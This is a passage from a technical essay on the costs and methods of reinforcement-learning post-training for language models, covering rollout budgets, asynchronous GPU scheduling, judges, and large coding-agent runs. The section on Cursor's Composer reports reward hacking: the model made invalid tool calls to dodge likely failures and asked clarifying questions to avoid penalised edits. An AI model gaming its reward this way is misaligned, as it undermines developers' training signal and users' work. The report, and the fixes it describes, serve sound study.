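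| | Chat answers | Maths solutions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written per update | 0.5 million | 8.2 million | 26 million, plus 77 million read |
| Scoring per update | 3 seconds on the server | A short program | Part of 1,024 sandbox-hours, $102 |
| Time per update | 54 seconds | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| Cost per update | $0.40 | $6.50 | $363 |
| Updates for $10,000 | 25,000 | 1,500 | 28 |
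| Rollouts for $10,000 | 26 million | 1.6 million | 28,000 |

**Chat answers.** The main constraint is preference data, since the developer can afford every method. One DPO pass over 100,000 pairs would take about 2.2 hours and cost $59, while collecting the pairs at an assumed 50 cents each would cost $50,000. Gradient noise is not a problem because the developer can afford far more rollouts than a reward model can usefully score. The policy would probably start to exploit the reward model long before 26 million rollouts. DPO or a short RLHF run makes sense, with new comparisons of the current policy's answers if the budget allows.

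A program can score **maths solutions** fairly reliably at almost no cost, so reinforcement learning can run for a long time. GRPO and RLOO are suitable methods, and at this batch size a critic would probably not be worth the expense. Rejection sampling is a reasonable first stage, though it saves only a modest amount compared with GRPO. With 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems and a success rate of 25%, generating the rollouts and fine-tuning on the correct ones would cost about $600, while using the same rollouts for GRPO would cost about $1,000.

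The budget may still be too small for a complete run. *JustRL* raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 28% to 58%, but this took 4,000 steps. If the solutions grew to 16,000 tokens, each update would take 43 minutes and the budget would cover only about 530 updates.

**Agent tasks.** At a success rate of 5%, the 28,000 rollouts would include only 1,400 successes, and 44% of groups would be degenerate, so it matters a great deal that the model can already do some of the tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter agent trained with rejection sampling and then DAPO. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a failure on a small budget. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair whole software repositories first collapsed, then trained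 stably without learning, and Verma turned to on-policy distillation.

Smaller batches would allow more updates, about 220 with 128 rollouts each. Wei and colleagues found critics most useful in this setting. A full-sized critic would increase the compute per rollout by about 44%, so it would save compute overall only if it reduced the number of rollouts needed by more than 31%. A learned reward model could also distinguish between failed attempts that the tests score the same, as *SWE-RM* proposes for software agents, but it would bring back the risk of overoptimisation.

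### Keeping the GPUs busy during hour-long tasks

In the agent case, the model is reading or writing for only about seven minutes of the hour. The server's GPU memory can hold the caches of about 22 full-length rollouts. If these caches stayed there while the tools ran, an update would take 51 hours instead of 10. The table assumes that the software moves idle caches to ordinary memory and works on other rollouts in the meantime. The estimate also includes attention, which, assuming 64 heads per layer, takes more operations at this length than the rest of the network.

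More servers would shorten the update, but a synchronous one can never take less than an hour. An asynchronous run avoids this limit. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, explain how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, makes a first guess at dividing the GPUs. Generation and training should take equally long, which gives

$$\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{gen}}} = \frac{(1+\rho)\,s_{\text{gen}}}{s_{\text{train}}}$$

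Here *n* is the number of GPUs, ρ is the number of new tokens read per token written, *s*<sub>gen</sub> is the number of tokens each GPU writes per second, and *s*<sub>train</sub> is the number each GPU trains on per second. In the agent case, ρ = 3, *s*<sub>gen</sub> = 165 and *s*<sub>train</sub> = 781, so the ratio of training GPUs to generating GPUs is 0.85. Of 64 GPUs, 35 would generate and 29 would train, with an update every 75 minutes.

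The average policy lag is the number of rollouts in progress divided by the batch size. About 830 rollouts would be in progress at any time, so the lag would be 0.8 updates with batches of 1,024 and 6.5 with batches of 128. Smaller batches allow more frequent updates, but the data comes from a policy more updates behind the current one. Per-token importance weights can probably correct for a lag of this size.

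### When checking costs as much as writing

Essays have no hidden tests, but a judge can grade them. If the judge writes 200 tokens on each of ten criteria for a 500-token essay, it writes four times as much as the policy did. For research reports, reading can take more compute than writing. Checking 50 claims, each against a 3,000-token source, means reading 150,000 tokens, which is more than the whole rollout in the agent case.

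A reference answer makes a cheap judge much more useful. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter agents to answer questions by searching the web. Many earlier projects had rewarded word overlap with the reference answer, which can give a high score to a wrong answer that shares most of its words. Replacing this reward with a small language-model judge clearly improved the agents. The judge cost a fifth as much as the one used for final evaluation and agreed with it 97.62% of the time. But these questions have short known answers, so the result is weak evidence about judging a ten-page report.

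If no reference exists, a developer can check a few claims in each answer. Wu and colleagues' method for finding likely errors cut the number of checks by a factor of 4.4 for four-sentence biographies and 5.7 for eight-sentence ones. In the same study, training an 8-billion-parameter model against a general reward model, without these checks, lowered the share of correct claims in the shorter biographies from 69.6% to 65.4%.

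DPO and rejection sampling can help here too, because the developer pays for each judgement once and can train on it several times. If the judge is unreliable, a small set of carefully checked pairs is probably a better use of the budget than a long reinforcement learning run.

### When a task happens only once

Group baselines need several attempts from the same starting point, which a coding sandbox allows because software can copy it. When every rollout in a group fails, *VH-GPO* (2026) uses such copies to let a teacher continue from a saved state until it succeeds. The method then looks for the earliest point on the teacher's path from which the student can finish alone.

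A conversation with a real user can't be restarted to get a second answer to the same request. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model on such data. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, learns from which suggestions people accept, and handles over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). DPO doesn't fit this data because it needs a pair of answers to each request. Fine-tuning on accepted suggestions would work, but it would ignore the rejected ones.

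Policy-gradient training is still possible with a different baseline. The simplest is the average reward over all requests, but it makes the gradient noisier. Suppose people accept 90% of suggestions on half of the requests and 10% on the other half. The average squared difference between the reward and the overall average is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a baseline that knows each request's own acceptance rate. If gradient size is unrelated to reward, the overall average needs about 2.8 times as many interactions for the same precision. A critic such as SAO's can avoid some of these extra interactions by predicting which requests are easy. Hou and colleagues tested online learning only with simulated changes in user preferences, and they caution that learning from real users would require stronger safeguards and privacy review.

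Cursor's main coding model, Composer, also learns from live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens and can produce a new version in about five hours. The short cycle keeps the data nearly on-policy, but the signal is noisy, so training needs large batches. In an A/B test with live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

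Composer also exploited gaps in the reward. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after monitoring showed that edits were becoming rarer.

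### What the large coding runs do differently

Two large training runs mostly fit the analysis. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding agent built from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one built from the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, which was further pretrained on code. Both runs therefore started with models that could already solve many tasks.

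Cognition and Cursor put a lot of work into making rollouts more efficient. Cognition trained a draft model for speculative decoding during the run and generated at low precision. Applied Compute reports that a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3 runs well on two servers, whereas a 16-bit copy needs four. Cursor used 4-bit arithmetic in the trainer's forward pass to match the generator, but 8-bit arithmetic in the backward pass, which the generator doesn't run. It also saved snapshots of unfinished sandboxes so that a hardware failure wouldn't waste long rollouts.

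The rewards are less simple than the agent case would suggest. For each level of reasoning effort *e*, Cognition uses

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *C* is the rollout's cost, and λ<sub>*e*</sub> sets the price of effort. Suppose an extra dollar per task raises the success rate from 50% to 56%. At λ = 0.05 per dollar the expected reward rises by 0.01, so spending the dollar is worthwhile. At λ = 0.10 it falls by 0.04. Cognition matches each λ to the trade-off that the starting model already makes at that effort level, with the aim of improving all levels in one run.

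When every rollout in a group fails, a penalty on resource use still gives a training signal, but that signal favours the failures that used the least. If the penalties range from 0.02 to 0.10 around an average of 0.06, the failure with the smallest penalty gets an advantage of 0.04. This is small compared with the advantage of a rare success, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make it large. Cursor leaves out that division for this reason.

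Cursor's own penalty grows more slowly as a rollout gets longer:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the penalty curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, one more unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty at *x* = 3 but 0.1 at *x* = 99. This discourages wasted effort on easy tasks but punishes long work on hard ones less than a linear penalty would. The two runs used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from their results which penalty is better.

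Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, which matter to users but which hidden tests can't measure. These rewards need supervision. During training, the model began to put long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal, so Cursor added rewards to correct such habits.

The largest departure is in the baseline. Long, expensive rollouts should favour a critic, but Composer 2 used fixed-size groups. Its batches may have been large enough for a group average to work as well, as Wei and colleagues' results would predict. Cursor also allocated rollouts simply. It trained on each prompt once and sampled harder tasks more often later in the run, judging difficulty by simple measures such as the number of turns. This approach requires a steady supply of new tasks. The next version, Composer 2.5, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks,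 and Cursor created harder ones during the run as the model began to solve most of the existing ones.

Cognition uses a length-weighted baseline, which it says makes training much more stable. This is the minimum-variance baseline derived earlier if a rollout's squared gradient norm grows in proportion to its token count. However, length was a poor proxy for gradient size in Li and colleagues' per-token baseline.

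SWE-2 scored 4.5 to 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on four coding benchmarks. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, which resembles its training tasks, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, hardly more than the 73.0% that Kimi K2.5's developers had reported. Training on realistic tasks thus seems to help mainly on similar tasks.

### Reinforcement learning for $4.71

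At the other end of the range, Chung and Du trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model for PocketRL on a single RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, in 7.3 hours for $4.71. The run made 500 updates, each with 16 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 64,000 rollouts. Each rollout cost about 86 times less than in the maths case above. A roughly 60-fold difference comes from the model being four to five times smaller and its answers having shrunk to about 600 tokens by the end.

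The rest comes largely from cheaper hardware, which PocketRL can use because it needs little memory. Standard training of this model takes 113 GiB for the weights and the optimiser's records, half of it for the optimiser, while PocketRL takes 18 GiB. It uses one 16-bit copy of the weights for both generating and training, and adds half a byte per weight to record rounding errors, so that small updates accumulate instead of disappearing. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, leaving out this record lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%.

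Chung and Du also compress the gradient. The inputs to each layer vary mainly in a few directions, so they find 128 such directions and store the gradient only along them. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this kept 45.5% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 7.3% for random directions.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% on six maths tests when half of the noisy gradient was discarded, against 40.1% with the full gradient. Chung and Du suggest that compression may keep the model from fitting noise. However, all methods used the same learning rate, so the full gradient may have needed a different one. The result fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning needs to change a model very little.

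Compression, and the cheaper GPU it allowed, cut the cost of PocketRL's training run by about 90%, from $46.42 on two H100s to $4.71. Six released models trained from the same starting point averaged 42.1%, at estimated costs of $54 to $1,077. PocketRL cost much less than any of them but was less accurate than the best, which scored 45.2%. The $4.71 excludes evaluation, storage, idle time and the experiments behind the method. At Olmo's ratio of trial runs to final runs, including trial runs would raise the cost to about $52 to $66.

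Training a larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, for 100 updates cost $23.53 on four RTX 5090s and raised its average score from 47.9% to 64.7%. Chung and Du capped answers at 3,000 tokens in both training and testing, so part of that gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.
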